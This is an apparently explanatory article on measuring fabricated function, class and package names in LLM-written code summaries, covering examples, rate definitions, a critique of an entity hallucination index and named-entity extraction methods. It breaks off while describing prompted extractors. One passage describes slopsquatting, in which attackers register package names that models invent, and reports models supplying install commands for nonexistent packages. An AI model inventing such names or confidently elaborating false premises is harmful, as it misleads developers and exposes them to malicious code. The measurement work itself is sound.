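# Measuring fabricated entities in LLM-written code summaries with named-entity recognition and human checks

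## What a fabricated entity in a code summary is

A code summary describes a piece of source code in natural language, typically covering what a function takes in, what it returns and which other parts of the program it relies on. Large language models now write these summaries for single functions and for whole repositories (the collections of files that make up software projects). Most of the names in a machine-written summary occur in the code, but models occasionally include a fabricated entity, which is a function, class, data type or service that exists neither in the program nor in anything the program uses.

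Many people rely on these summaries. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), a vendor's survey, 78% of 1,149 respondents used AI to explain or understand existing code, and 74% used it to write documentation. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that 42% used Claude for code understanding every day. Staff at an AI company are not typical, but Sonar's survey also found widespread use.

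An invented name does damage because people who read a code summary usually have not read the code. They may search for a function that does not exist, write a call to it, or explain the program wrongly to a colleague. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), who propose the *ReFEree* method for scoring the factual consistency of code summaries, link inaccurate summaries to delayed debugging and higher maintenance costs, based on earlier software-engineering studies.

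Fabricated package names also create a security risk. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, describe an attack called slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a package under a name that models tend to invent, and a developer who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. They asked 17 open-weight models to use things that do not exist, including a JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite. Sixteen of the 17 complied with that request, and the largest supplied an install command, a set of configuration options and a security tip. The researchers had put the false name in the request, and the models were writing code, so the rates do not carry over to summaries. They do suggest that size alone will not solve the problem, since models with at least 80 billion parameters still fabricated on 61% of the requests for plausible but nonexistent packages and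 features.

Answering questions about existing code is closer to summarizing it, but the evidence here is thin. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) tested a range of models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, on 15 such questions. On average, the models hallucinated in their answers to 58.3% of the questions, and even the model with the fewest hallucinated answers gave six.

### Names in code and names in prose

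A code entity is a named element of a program, such as a function, class, variable, data type or library. Because programming languages have strict grammars, software can list the entities in a piece of code very reliably. A parser reads the source code according to the language's grammar and produces an abstract syntax tree, in which each element of the program is a node and the elements it contains are nodes below it. For example, a method (Java's term for a function that belongs to a class) has its own node, with nodes below it for the parameters and for each statement in the body. A script can then collect the names from the tree into a list, and an evaluator can check a summary against that list.

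English prose has no formal grammar that a parser could use to pick out the names in a summary. Named-entity recognition (NER) finds the names in a text and assigns each one a type. For code summaries, the types are classes, functions, variables and so on, instead of the people, places and organisations used for news articles. The tool or model that performs NER on the summary is called the extractor, and it makes mistakes that a parser does not. For example, "List" in a summary may be a Java type or an ordinary English word, and the extractor can only tell which from the context.

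One study, *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2025), examined summaries entity by entity. It presented the Entity Tracing Framework, a pipeline that traces each name in a summary back to the code. The researchers had seven language models from the Granite, Llama 3, CodeLlama and Mistral families summarise Java methods, and Java experts annotated 411 of the summaries. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the study's error rates describe an older generation, but its definitions and examples are less dated.

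### The getJobID example

One method in the study is called getJobID. It takes a single argument, jobName, and does nothing but return −1. Granite-20B nevertheless summarized it as connecting to a database, trying to retrieve the job's ID using jobName, and storing a "jobStatus" in a variable.

| Item in the summary | What the code contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| jobStatus, a variable | Nothing of that name | Fabricated entity |
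| getJobID, which queries a database | A method of that name, which only returns −1 | Misdescribed entity |
| jobName, the key for the lookup | An argument of that name, but no lookup | Misdescribed entity |
| jobId, the value retrieved | A valid entity, by the study's reckoning, but no retrieval | Misdescribed entity |
| The database | No trace of one | False claim without a name to count |

The entity jobStatus does not exist in the code, so there is no need to check whether its description is right. Maharaj and colleagues treat jobId as a correct entity in an incorrect context, because the name is valid but the claim that it is fetched from a database is false. An evaluator who accepts only declared variables might object that "job ID" is merely part of the method's name. That objection does not apply to getJobID itself, which exists but does not do what the summary claims.

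The database row is hard to classify. Nothing in the code supports a database, but "the database" is a common noun rather than the name of a program element, so an extractor that looks for classes and variables may miss it. If the model had written "JobDatabase", the summary would contain a second fabricated entity. Instead, the summary's count of fabricated entities is one, even though the entire lookup is made up. False statements about real entities need a separate check.

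Maharaj and colleagues attribute the error to what they call name bias, in which the model relies on what an identifier means in English and overlooks what the code does. For example, the name getJobID suggests a method that gets a job ID, and methods that get IDs often query databases, so a model might mention a database that the code never uses. In their data, name bias accounted for 13.2% of the hallucinations and code complexity for 52.1%.

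Bae and colleagues had three annotators review 300 summaries by Qwen-Coder and two models from 2023, CodeLlama and GPT-4. Of the inconsistencies the annotators found, 14% concerned names, 15% types and 35% functionality, and another 33% were statements irrelevant to the code or impossible to verify from it. The 14% only approximates the share of fabricated entities, because it includes cases where a summary confuses two real entities that share a name, and some invented entities were presumably counted in the 33%. Still, an evaluator who counts only fabricated names will miss most of the errors in a typical bad summary.

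### Cases near the line

Dasu and colleagues offer a practical test for faults in generated code, which is whether a perfect debugger could fix the fault without changing what the code is grounded in. A wrong boundary in a sorting routine passes because the algorithm is real, but an import of a nonexistent module fails because someone has to replace the import. The test adapts well to summaries. An editor can correct the sentence about getJobID and keep the name, but has to remove the mention of jobStatus.

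Two real cases show where fabricated entities are harder to identify. The first, also from Maharaj and colleagues, involves a Java method called int16, which adds a column of 16-bit integers to a table. Llama3-70B's summary introduced an int16 data type and discussed the rest of the logic as if that type were valid. Java has no such type, though Go does, and several models that the researchers tried as checkers missed the error. Because "int16" occurs in the code as the method's name, comparing only the strings would find a match and miss the fabricated type. This is why NER assigns a type to each name as well as finding it.

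The other case comes from *DeepWiki and the loss of control*, by the maintainer of Codebook, a spell checker for code. DeepWiki, a website of AI-written documentation for software projects, presented an extension for the editor VS Code as the primary way to install Codebook. The maintainer had never published the extension, and it did not work, but unfinished code for it was in the repository, as someone pointed out when the maintainer complained. Under the definition used for counting, the extension is a misdescribed entity rather than a fabricated one, because it exists in the code but the documentation got its status wrong. The maintainer, who calls the extension "non-existent", would probably find this distinction pedantic, and it does not help users who go looking for the extension. It matters to the evaluator because comparing names with the code could not have caught the error.

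### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination

Most papers call all of these errors hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that researchers still have no consensus definition of the term. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) define code hallucination as plausible output that relies on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements". That definition covers jobStatus, but "context-unsupported" also includes much that may be true.

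Work on summarising ordinary documents supplied the usual distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which a reader cannot verify from the source. Maharaj and colleagues apply this distinction to code. They treat a name that the matching step cannot find in the code as a sign of extrinsic hallucination, and a false description of a name that it does find as intrinsic. Under this scheme, jobStatus is extrinsic and the retrieval of jobId is intrinsic.

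Equating "extrinsic" with "fabricated" works as a first approximation, but the terms differ in meaning. An extrinsic statement is not necessarily false, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out. For example, a method's summary might mention a real class defined in another file. The mention is extrinsic because the method's text cannot confirm that the class exists. Unmatched names can be real for other reasons too. An extrinsic statement also doesn't have to name a code entity, and sentences about a method's business purpose often don't.

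An intrinsic hallucination can also contain an invented entity. If a summary claimed that getJobID returns jobStatus, the code would refute it, since the method returns −1, but jobStatus would still be an invention. Whether a misdescribed entity counts as extrinsic can depend on how much of the code the reader has. Suppose a summary claimed that a nightly scheduler calls getJobID, when no scheduler in the project does. A reader with only the method would have to call the claim extrinsic, but someone with the whole repository could show it to be false.

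"Extrinsic" and "intrinsic" describe how a statement relates to the source the evaluator supplies, while "fabricated" means that something does not exist. *HalluLens* (2025) adds another meaning by redefining extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. Without a definition, an "extrinsic hallucination rate" for code summaries could therefore mean several things, so "fabrication rate" is the safer label. Because a package name that is unregistered today may belong to a real package next month, an evaluator should also record which version of the code and of any package registry the check used.

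### Precision, recall and F1

An automatic check for fabricated entities can flag a real name or miss an invented one. Precision and recall measure these errors separately.

Take a set of summaries that name 100 code entities, of which 10 are fabricated. An automatic check flags 16 names, and 8 of those are among the 10. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 8/16, or 0.50. Recall is the share of fabricated entities that the check flags: 8/10, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

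F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average would be, so a check cannot get a high F1 by flagging every name. Accuracy is a poor substitute when fabrications are rare. The check in the example classifies 90 of 100 names correctly (8 fabricated, 82 real), but a check that never flagged anything would also get 90 right.

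Maharaj and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. In the example, F1 for the real names is about 0.94, which brings macro F1 to 0.78, even though the check is no better at finding fabrications. The study's main result, a macro F1 of 0.73 with the 2024 model GPT-4o, may likewise be higher than the F1 for hallucinations alone. That score is also based on verdicts about whether whole summaries are hallucinated, so it doesn't measure how well the framework identifies individual invented names.

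### From definition to measurement

In the example, the true fabrication rate is 10%, but the automatic check alone would give 16%. To correct this kind of error, an evaluator first chooses which kinds of name to count and what to divide by. An extractor then pulls the names out of the summaries, and a program checks whether each one matches a name in the reference code, which includes the code itself and any index of the repository and its libraries. Next, people read a sample of the summaries beside the code. They decide which unmatched names are fabricated, and they look for fabrications among the matched names and the names the extractor missed. Finally, the evaluator uses this human sample to estimate the error in the automatic count and correct it.

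## Choosing what to count and which rate to report

Granite-20B's summary of getJobID contains one fabricated entity if local variables count, and none otherwise. An evaluator should decide what to count, including whether to count a repeated name more than once, before seeing any results, because these choices can change which model ranks first.

### Which types of name count

In *Code and Named Entity Recognition in StackOverflow*, Tabassum, Maddela and colleagues (2020) annotated 15,372 sentences from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They used 20 entity types, 8 of them for code. The other 12, which they call natural-language entities, are applications, user-interface elements, programming languages, data structures, algorithms, file types, file names, versions, devices, operating systems, websites and user names.

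Maharaj and colleagues took their types for the Entity Tracing Framework (ETF) from this list. Their extraction prompt keeps all 12 natural-language types and 7 of the 8 code types, dropping in-line code.

Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025) counted a narrower set of names in *DocAgent*. Their system, developed at Meta, uses several language-model agents to write docstrings, the descriptions that Python programmers place inside a function or class. To evaluate the docstrings, they told a model to extract only names that belong to the repository itself and to skip language keywords, built-in types and common external libraries.

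| Code type | Example | ETF | DocAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | ColumnInt16 | Yes | Yes |
| Function | getJobID | Yes | Yes, including methods |
| Variable | jobStatus | Yes | Attributes only |
| Library | dotenv-vault-lite | Yes | Not common external ones |
| Data type | int16 | Yes | Not built-in ones |
| Value | −1 | Yes | No |
| HTML or XML tag | span | Yes | No |
| In-line code | target.array() | No | No |

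Attributes are variables that belong to a class or object, so a strict reading of DocAgent's rule excludes jobStatus, which the summary presents as an ordinary variable. The rule might also miss the int16 data type if the extracting model took it for a built-in type. The narrow rule makes sense because a list of the repository's own components shows whether an internal name exists. But it risks missing invented packages, the fabrications that slopsquatting attackers exploit.

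For most evaluations, classes, functions, variables, data types and libraries are a sensible core set of entity types to count. Values fit less well. If a summary incorrectly stated that getJobID returns 0, the error would be a false statement about a real method, and calling "0" a fabricated entity would add nothing. An in-line code fragment such as target.array() contains two names, so it is better to split it and count each name under its own type.

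Some of the natural-language types are worth counting separately. A file name is as easy to check as a function name, and a summary that mentions a nonexistent settings file can waste as much of a reader's time as one that mentions a nonexistent class. An invented service would usually fall under "application". Reporting these types separately keeps the core rate comparable with other studies without hiding some errors that readers care about.

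### Where a name ends and when it counts again

Tabassum and colleagues' annotators marked the longest span that forms a name, so they marked "SGML parser" as one entity rather than just "SGML". They left out modifiers, so in "Plain C" they marked only "C".

The span rule can change the count. In Maharaj and colleagues' study, the code of one method mentions an error type called HubException, and a model's summary referred to a "Hub" API and a "Hub database", neither of which is in the code. Under the longest-span rule, these count as two fabricated entities. If the extractor stops at "Hub", they count as one entity mentioned twice. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator applies it to every model.

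Repeated mentions have a similar effect. If a summary contains the fabricated name jobStatus three times and the real name getJobID once, 75% of its mentions are fabricated but only 50% of its distinct names are. Yang and colleagues count distinct names. The human-labelled data from Maharaj and colleagues seem closer to a count of mentions. They contain 9,933 items from 411 summaries, about 24 per summary, whereas the study's comparison of models gives averages of only 7 to 10 code entities per summary. The annotators judged entity–sentence pairs, so a name that appears in three sentences probably appears three times in the data.

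Distinct names are the better unit for a fabrication rate. Someone misled about jobStatus is misled about one variable, however often the summary repeats it, and a count of mentions lets a wordy model dilute its errors by repeating real names. There are two complications:

- **The same string can name two things.** In the int16 example, removing duplicates by spelling alone would merge the invented data type with the real method, so the unit should be the name together with its type.
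- **The same invention can appear in many summaries.** If a model invents one helper class in 40 summaries, readers can encounter it in 40 places. Duplicates should therefore come out within each summary and stay in across the set.

### Rates per name and per summary

The simplest rate comes from work on news. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, define precision-source as

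precision-source = N(h ∩ s) / N(h),

where N(h) is the number of named entities in the generated summary and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those that have a match in the source. In one of their examples, a model summarized an article about coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands and added a comparison with the UK, which the article never mentioned. If an extractor found those three names, precision-source would be 2/3. Subtracting it from 1 gives the unmatched share, here 1/3.

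The unmatched share is not a fabrication rate, because a name can be missing from the source without being invented. They measured a precision-source of only 79.3% for the reference summaries in the test portion of XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. XSUM often uses an article's first sentence as the summary and the rest as the source, so a name that appears only in the first sentence has no match, even though no model invented it. The same problem arises when a code summary names a real class from another file.

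DocAgent's Existence Ratio has the same form:

Existence Ratio = verified entities / extracted entities.

It counts distinct names from the repository and treats an entity as "verified" if the entity appears in a graph of the repository's components and their dependencies. The ratio therefore rises as fabrication falls, and 1 minus the ratio is again an unmatched share.

The alternative is to count summaries:

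share of summaries affected = summaries with at least one fabricated entity / all summaries.

The share of summaries with at least one error can be far higher than the error rate per name, even on identical labels. In Maharaj and colleagues' data, annotators marked 303 of 9,933 items as incorrect, or 3.05%. The researchers classed a summary as hallucinated if it contained at least one such item, and 130 of the 411 summaries did, or 31.63%. Most of these labels concern what a summary says about an entity rather than whether the entity exists, but both rates would be calculated the same way for fabrications. The 3.05% also depends on counting 606 items whose sentences turned out to be irrelevant to the entity. Without them, the rate is 3.25%.

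A simple formula relates the two kinds of rate. If each name has the same probability p of being fabricated, independently of the others, then a summary with n names contains at least one fabrication with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each name independently has a 5% chance of being fabricated, a summary with 5 names has a 23% chance of containing a fabrication, and one with 20 names has a 64% chance. A model that writes longer summaries will therefore have a larger share of summaries with fabrications, even if each name is as reliable as those from other models.

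Real errors are not independent. With p = 3.05% and about 24 items per summary, the formula predicts that 53% of the summaries would contain an error, but 32% did. The errors cluster, at about 2.3 per affected summary, much as they do in the getJobID summary. An evaluator therefore has to count both the per-item and per-summary rates, because the formula can't reliably convert one into the other.

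### Testing the Entity Hallucination Index

Some measures combine several quantities into one score. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose an Entity Hallucination Index (EHI) for summaries of ordinary text. It compares the entities in the source document (I), a reference summary that serves as a model answer (R), and the generated summary (G). The index uses five factors, where n( ) is the number of entities in a set.

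| Factor | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Extractiveness (EF) | 3n(I∩R∩G) / [n(I) + n(R) + n(G)] | Entities in all three texts |
| Positive hallucination (PH) | 2n(R∩G) / [n(R) + n(G)] | Entities the reference supports but the source lacks |
| Over-focus (OF) | 2n(I∩G) / [n(I) + n(G)] | Source entities that the reference left out |
| Negative hallucination (NH) | Share of G found in neither I nor R | Invented entities |
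| Lost focus (LF) | [n(R) − n(I∩R) + n(I∩R∩G)] / [n(R) + n(G)] | Reference entities that the summary omits |

The index is then

EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF).

Despite the word "hallucination" in its name, a higher value is supposed to mean a more faithful summary.

An easy way to test such an index is to compute it for a perfect summary and for a worthless one. Code usually has no reference summary, so let the source and reference sets be identical. A perfect summary names exactly the entities in that set. EF, PH and OF are then 1, NH is 0 and LF is 0.5, so

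EHI = 2e / (2e + 1 + e + e^0.5) ≈ 0.503.

Now take a summary with the same number of entities, all of them invented. NH is 1, the other four factors are 0, and

EHI = 2 / (2 + e + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.298.

| Invented names in the summary | EHI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.503 |
| One in ten | 0.489 |
| Half | 0.419 |
| All | 0.298 |

The index falls as fabrication rises, but it always stays between about 0.20 and 0.64. A summary with one invented name in ten scores almost the same as a perfect one. The range is narrow because the formula takes the exponential of each factor. Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so each term lies between 1 and about 2.72, and no term can dominate the sum or become negligible.

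This means the formula as printed cannot produce two of the published EHI values. Katwe and colleagues give 0.92 for a financial summary whose entities are correct and 0.19 for a news summary with the wrong politician.

Two of the factors also don't match their descriptions. The lost-focus factor is 0.5 for a perfect summary, which omits nothing, and 0 for a summary that omits every real entity. The over-focus factor is highest for the perfect summary, which has no surplus entities. Rewriting both factors to fit their descriptions would change the two test values to about 0.64 and 0.27. The scale would be better but still odd.

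The evidence that EHI tracks factual accuracy is weak too. Across 16 summarization systems, Katwe and colleagues found that EHI had a correlation of 0.58 with the average human score, but only 0.15 with the human rating for consistency, the rating closest to factual accuracy. In their medical example, EHI ranked a bad summary with fabricated conditions (0.298) above a good one that used synonyms (0.272). Mapping the synonyms to shared medical concepts corrected the order. For code summaries, a plain fabrication rate is easier to interpret because it runs from 0 when no names are invented to 1 when all are.

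### How the denominator changes the ranking

The choice of denominator matters even for simple rates. Maharaj and colleagues published the unmatched share, the average number of code entities and the average summary length for each of their seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Unmatched share | Code entities per summary | Unmatched names per summary | Unmatched names per 100 units of length |
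|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-20B | 19.64% | 7.10 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 19.05% | 8.22 | 1.57 | 0.56 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.65% | 8.64 | 1.52 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.22% | 6.96 | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| Llama3-8B | 12.77% | 9.45 | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| Granite-34B | 12.41% | 6.55 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama3-70B | 8.69% | 10.01 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The per-summary figures are up to 3% too low because the percentages are shares of all extracted names, including the few natural-language ones. Correcting for this doesn't change the models' ranking. The study gives no unit for length, which is presumably measured in words or tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so the last column is useful only for comparing these models with each other.

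Maharaj and colleagues write that Granite-20B has the most unmatched entities, which is true of the share of entities that are unmatched. By count, a typical CodeLlama-34B summary has more, about 1.6 against 1.4 for Granite-20B, because it names more entities in total. CodeLlama-7B also has a higher count than Granite-20B. When the count is divided by summary length, Granite-20B ranks highest by a wide margin because its summaries are by far the shortest.

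The best model also depends on the rate. Llama3-70B has the lowest unmatched share and the fewest unmatched names relative to summary length, but Granite-34B has the fewest per summary. This is partly because Granite-34B names fewer code entities, 6.55 per summary against 10.01 for Llama3-70B.

The rates measure different things, so none of these rankings is the correct one. A developer deciding whether to trust a name in a summary needs the share of names that are fabricated. An editor correcting the summaries will care more about the number of fabricated names per summary. Length is the least useful denominator, since a model can lower the rate by adding sentences that name nothing, but it can still help when models write at very different lengths.

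The figures in the table all describe unmatched names, which people have not confirmed as fabrications. Maharaj and colleagues take Granite-20B's high share as a sign of content unrelated to the code. That may be right, but the differences could also reflect how each model writes. For instance, if a model writes "prepared statement" for PreparedStatement, a string comparison may not match the two. A few such habits could reverse the gap of 0.6 percentage points between Granite-20B and CodeLlama-34B.

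Any rate of this kind can also favor a model that says less, and a low fabrication rate means little if the summaries barely mention the code. For news summaries, Nan and colleagues addressed this by adding a recall score, the share of names in the reference summary that also appear in the generated one. Without reference summaries, an evaluator of code summaries can at least report how many real entities each summary names.

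### Pooled and per-summary averages

A fabrication rate for a set of summaries can still mean two things. The evaluator can pool all the names and divide once, or calculate a rate for each summary and average the rates. If summary i names n_i entities and f_i of them are fabricated, then for N summaries

pooled rate = (f_1 + … + f_N) / (n_1 + … + n_N)

per-summary average = (f_1/n_1 + … + f_N/n_N) / N.

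Suppose one summary names 20 entities and another names 2, and each contains one fabrication. The pooled rate is 2/22, or 9.1%. The per-summary average is the mean of 5% and 50%, or 27.5%. The average is higher because it gives both summaries the same weight, so a single fabrication in a summary with very few names counts heavily. Pooling weights every name equally, which gives summaries with more names more influence on the rate.

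The gap between them has an exact form. If r_i = f_i/n_i is the rate for summary i, then

pooled rate − per-summary average = Cov(n, r) / mean(n),

where Cov(n, r) is the covariance between the number of names in a summary and its fabrication rate. The two figures agree when longer summaries are no more and no less prone to fabrication than shorter ones. If shorter summaries have higher rates, as in the example, the pooled figure is lower.

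Nan and colleagues report both rates, calling the pooled one "micro" and the per-summary average "macro". On XSUM, with a model trained on the original data, precision-source was 93.6% pooled and 93.9% averaged, so the choice hardly mattered. The gap was larger when they measured the share of a generated summary's names that also appear in the reference summary. On Newsroom, a news dataset, that share was 62.9% pooled and 65.4% averaged. This use of "macro" is unrelated to macro F1, which averages over classes instead of summaries.

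A per-summary average is also undefined when a summary names no entities, because that summary's rate requires dividing by zero. The evaluator can drop such summaries or score them as free of fabrication, but the second option makes a model look better for saying little. The pooled rate avoids this problem, so it is the better default. It should appear beside the share of summaries that contain a fabrication, so that readers can see whether fabrications are spread out or concentrated in a few summaries.

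### DocAgent's results and its printed counts

Yang and colleagues tested their system, DocAgent, on 366 functions, methods and classes from nine Python repositories, using models from 2024 or earlier. With GPT-4o mini writing the docstrings, DocAgent reached an Existence Ratio of 95.74%. The ratio was 61.10% when the same model received only the code snippet and a request for documentation.

These are striking results, but the counts printed beside them don't produce them.

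| System | Verified, as printed | Extracted | Verified ÷ extracted | Ratio, as printed | Verified count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocAgent with GPT-4o mini | 265 | 305 | 86.9% | 95.74% | 292 |
| DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B | 354 | 600 | 59.0% | 88.17% | 529 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 366 | 347 | 105.5% | 61.10% | 212 |
| CodeLlama-34B alone | 366 | 488 | 75.0% | 68.03% | 332 |
| CodeLlama-13B completing code | 338 | 131 | 258.0% | 45.04% | 59 |

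A system can't verify 366 entities out of 347, so at least one column, probably "verified", must contain something other than its heading suggests. In all five rows, multiplying the printed ratio by the number of extracted entities gives a whole number, allowing for rounding. This would be very unlikely if the ratios had been calculated some other way. For a denominator of 305, only about 3% of percentages with two decimal places correspond to a whole count. The ratios are therefore very probably pooled rates over the extracted entities, and the last column shows the numerators that fit.

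It is unclear what the "verified" column contains. The number 366 is also the number of components in the test, which suggests a count of docstrings. But that doesn't fit the study's ablation, in which the researchers removed one feature of the system to see what it contributed. The ablation used only 50 components, yet its "verified" counts range from 164 to 190.

The discrepancy could do the most harm in the ablation. DocAgent normally documents a component only after documenting everything it depends on, and the ablation compared this order with a random one. With GPT-4o mini, the printed ratio fell from 94.64% to 86.75% under random order, which supports DocAgent's design. The printed counts would reverse the finding, giving 83.5% (187 of 224) for the normal order and 98.8% (164 of 166) for random order. With CodeLlama-34B, the counts and ratios favor the same order. All four ablation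 ratios correspond to whole numbers of extracted entities, so the ratios again look more trustworthy than the counts.

DocAgent with GPT-4o mini yielded 305 extracted entities from all 366 components (about 0.8 per component) but 224 from a random 50 of them (about 4.5 per component). Removing duplicates across the whole set might explain part of the difference, since a common name would then count once however many docstrings used it. If so, the Existence Ratio describes the set of distinct names more than the names a reader encounters in the docstrings.

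If the fitted counts are taken at face value, the denominator matters here too. CodeLlama-13B, which filled in docstrings by completing the surrounding code, has the worst ratio in the table, but it left only 72 names unmatched, against 135 for GPT-4o mini alone and 156 for CodeLlama-34B alone. DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B left 71 unmatched while naming more than four times as many entities as CodeLlama-13B. A count per docstring would make these two systems look almost equal, although DocAgent named 529 real entities and CodeLlama-13B named 59.

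The gap between DocAgent's 13 unmatched names and plain prompting's 135 is hard to attribute to counting rules, so it probably reflects a real difference. The cause is less certain. DocAgent could look up other parts of the repository, whereas the plain model saw only a snippet and had to guess at the rest. The reference list also came from the same dependency graph that DocAgent uses to organize its work, which may make its names easier to match.

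### The figures to publish

Readers could detect the problem in DocAgent's table because Yang and colleagues printed counts as well as percentages. A study that publishes only a percentage gives readers no way to notice such a slip, or to recalculate the rate with a different denominator. Every study of fabricated entities in code summaries should therefore publish:

- the entity types it counted, the rule for where a name ends, and the rule for repeated names
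- the number of summaries, including how many named no code entity
- the total number of code entities named
- the number of unmatched names and, separately, the number that people confirmed as fabricated
- the number of summaries with at least one fabricated entity
- the average summary length, with its unit, and the prompt that produced the summaries
- whether each average is pooled or per-summary, with a confidence interval (a range that allows for the limited sample)

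The earlier example had 100 code entities, with 16 flags and 10 fabrications. If those entities came from 20 summaries averaging 200 words, and the fabrications were spread over 7 of those summaries, the study would report an unmatched share of 16%, a pooled fabrication rate of 10%, 0.5 fabricated entities per summary, 0.25 per 100 words, and 35% of summaries affected. The average of the summaries' individual fabrication rates is the only rate that can't be calculated from these totals, so the study should also release a file with one row per summary, giving its number of entities and fabrications.

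## Extracting the names from the summary

Every figure on that list depends on the extractor's count of the names in the summaries. If the extractor misses a real name, the fabrication rate is slightly too high because the denominator shrinks, and if it misses a fabricated name, the rate is too low. The second error is easy to overlook because people check only the names the extractor finds.

### Words that may or may not be code

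A programmer can see that "list()" is code and that "listing" is probably English, but "list" alone could be either. Tabassum and colleagues give "go", "react", "spring", "while", "if" and "select" as further examples. *Explore-Construct-Filter*, a 2025 method for collecting facts about programming interfaces, has the same trouble with "print", which may be a verb or a method of Java's PrintWriter class.

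Ambiguous words, which could be either code words or ordinary words, are also common. In the Stack Overflow corpus, they occurred 92.57 times each on average, compared with 7.41 for ordinary words and 1.47 for code words.

Writers also turn identifiers into plain words. Tabassum and colleagues' annotators found "array list" where the class was ArrayList. In Maharaj and colleagues' study, CodeLlama-7B wrote "prepared statement" for PreparedStatement, and an extractor can miss that phrase. The extractor has to find the phrase before the next step can check whether it matches the class.

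The following made-up sentence contains most of these difficulties: "The method runs a prepared statement against the JobDatabase and returns `jobStatus` as a list."

### Rules based on spelling and markup

The oldest extractors use rules. Nguyen, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Software Entity Recognition with Noise-Robust Learning*, describe early tools that used regular expressions (search patterns for text) to find class and function names in developers' emails. A script for code summaries could work like this:

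1. Take every string in backticks, the marks that many models put around code.
2. Take every word followed by round or square brackets, such as getJobID().
3. Take every word with an underscore or an internal capital letter, such as JobDatabase.
4. Drop known exceptions, such as GitHub and JavaScript.

On the example sentence, the script finds JobDatabase and jobStatus. It is probably right to skip "list", but it probably should have extracted "prepared statement". Rules take little compute, give the same answer every time and can't return a name that isn't in the text.

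A script that relies on code markup alone to find names can miss most of them. Tabassum and colleagues found that 59.73% of the code entities in Stack Overflow posts had no code markup. Only 75.54% of the text that was marked as code was actually code, while 10.12% was ordinary language and the rest was other names, such as applications and version numbers.

They also tested a statistical model built on hand-written features, including capitalization, neighboring words, dictionaries, markup and regular expressions. Its precision was 71.77%, but it found only 39.70% of the names.

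People wrote those posts between 2008 and 2018, and language models probably mark code more consistently. But models differ in how they mark it. If one model puts every identifier in backticks and another rarely does, a rule-based extractor will find more of the first model's names, real and fabricated, so a comparison of the two would partly measure formatting.

### Trained taggers

A trained tagger learns from sentences in which people have marked the names. It then gives each word in a new sentence a label: B for the first word of a name, I for any later word in it, and O for a word outside any name. In the example, a good tagger would label "prepared" B, "statement" I and "against" O.

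SoftNER, which Tabassum and colleagues published in 2020, does this in five steps:

1. A tokenizer splits the sentence into words. Standard tools cut txScope.Complete() into five pieces, so the researchers wrote one that keeps such strings whole.
2. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each word into a vector that reflects its context. The researchers trained their version on 152 million sentences from Stack Overflow.
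3. A code recognizer judges from the word alone, without the sentence, whether it looks like code.
4. A segmenter judges from the sentence whether the word belongs to a name of any type.
5. The tagger weighs these three inputs and chooses labels for the whole sentence together, because a word's label depends partly on its neighbors' labels.

| Extractor | Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
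| Hand-written features | Stack Overflow | 71.77 | 39.70 | 51.12 |
| Ordinary BERT, fine-tuned | Stack Overflow | 77.02 | 45.92 | 57.54 |
| BERT trained on Stack Overflow, fine-tuned | Stack Overflow | 68.77 | 67.47 | 68.12 |
| SoftNER | Stack Overflow | 78.42 | 79.79 | 79.10 |
| SoftNER | GitHub | 61.92 | 60.26 | 61.08 |

"Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the model further on their labeled sentences. Recall jumps from the second row to the third because the model was trained on the right kind of text. A standard tagger trained on news articles did far worse than any of these, with a recall of 5.74% on the simpler task of finding names without classifying them by type.

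SoftNER's F1 was 18 points lower on GitHub readme files and issue reports than on Stack Overflow posts, and it missed about four in ten names in the GitHub text. Code summaries differ from both kinds of text, so neither score measures how well SoftNER would find names in them.

Fabricated names may be especially hard for a tagger to recognize because they may never have appeared in its training data. In the Stack Overflow corpus, 38% of the words inside names were new to the tagger. Training on Stack Overflow text raised accuracy on these words from 41% to 70%, which still leaves many errors.

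Nguyen and colleagues rechecked a sample from the SoftNER data and judged 17.79% of the labels wrong, compared with 9.17% in WikiSER, a dataset they built from Wikipedia. If they are right, even a perfect tagger would lose points on the SoftNER data. However, they list the SoftNER data as having 6,510 sentences, which is the size of its GitHub portion, so the error rate may not apply to the Stack Overflow posts used for the score of 79.10.

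WikiSER contains 1.7 million sentences and covers 12 types of entity, including libraries, applications and algorithms. It is less useful here than its size suggests because it leaves out classes, functions and variables, which Nguyen and colleagues consider easier to detect. Their best tagger reached an F1 of 73.9 on WikiSER. An evaluator could use such a tagger to find invented libraries or services, but would need another tool for code names such as jobStatus.

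### Prompted language models

The third option is to ask a language model for the names. Maharaj and colleagues prompt the model to act as an expert in Java and NER. Their prompt also lists the entity types and includes one worked example and the summary. The model returns each name with its type in a fixed format, which a program converts into a list. This approach needs no training data, and the evaluator can change the entity types by editing the prompt.

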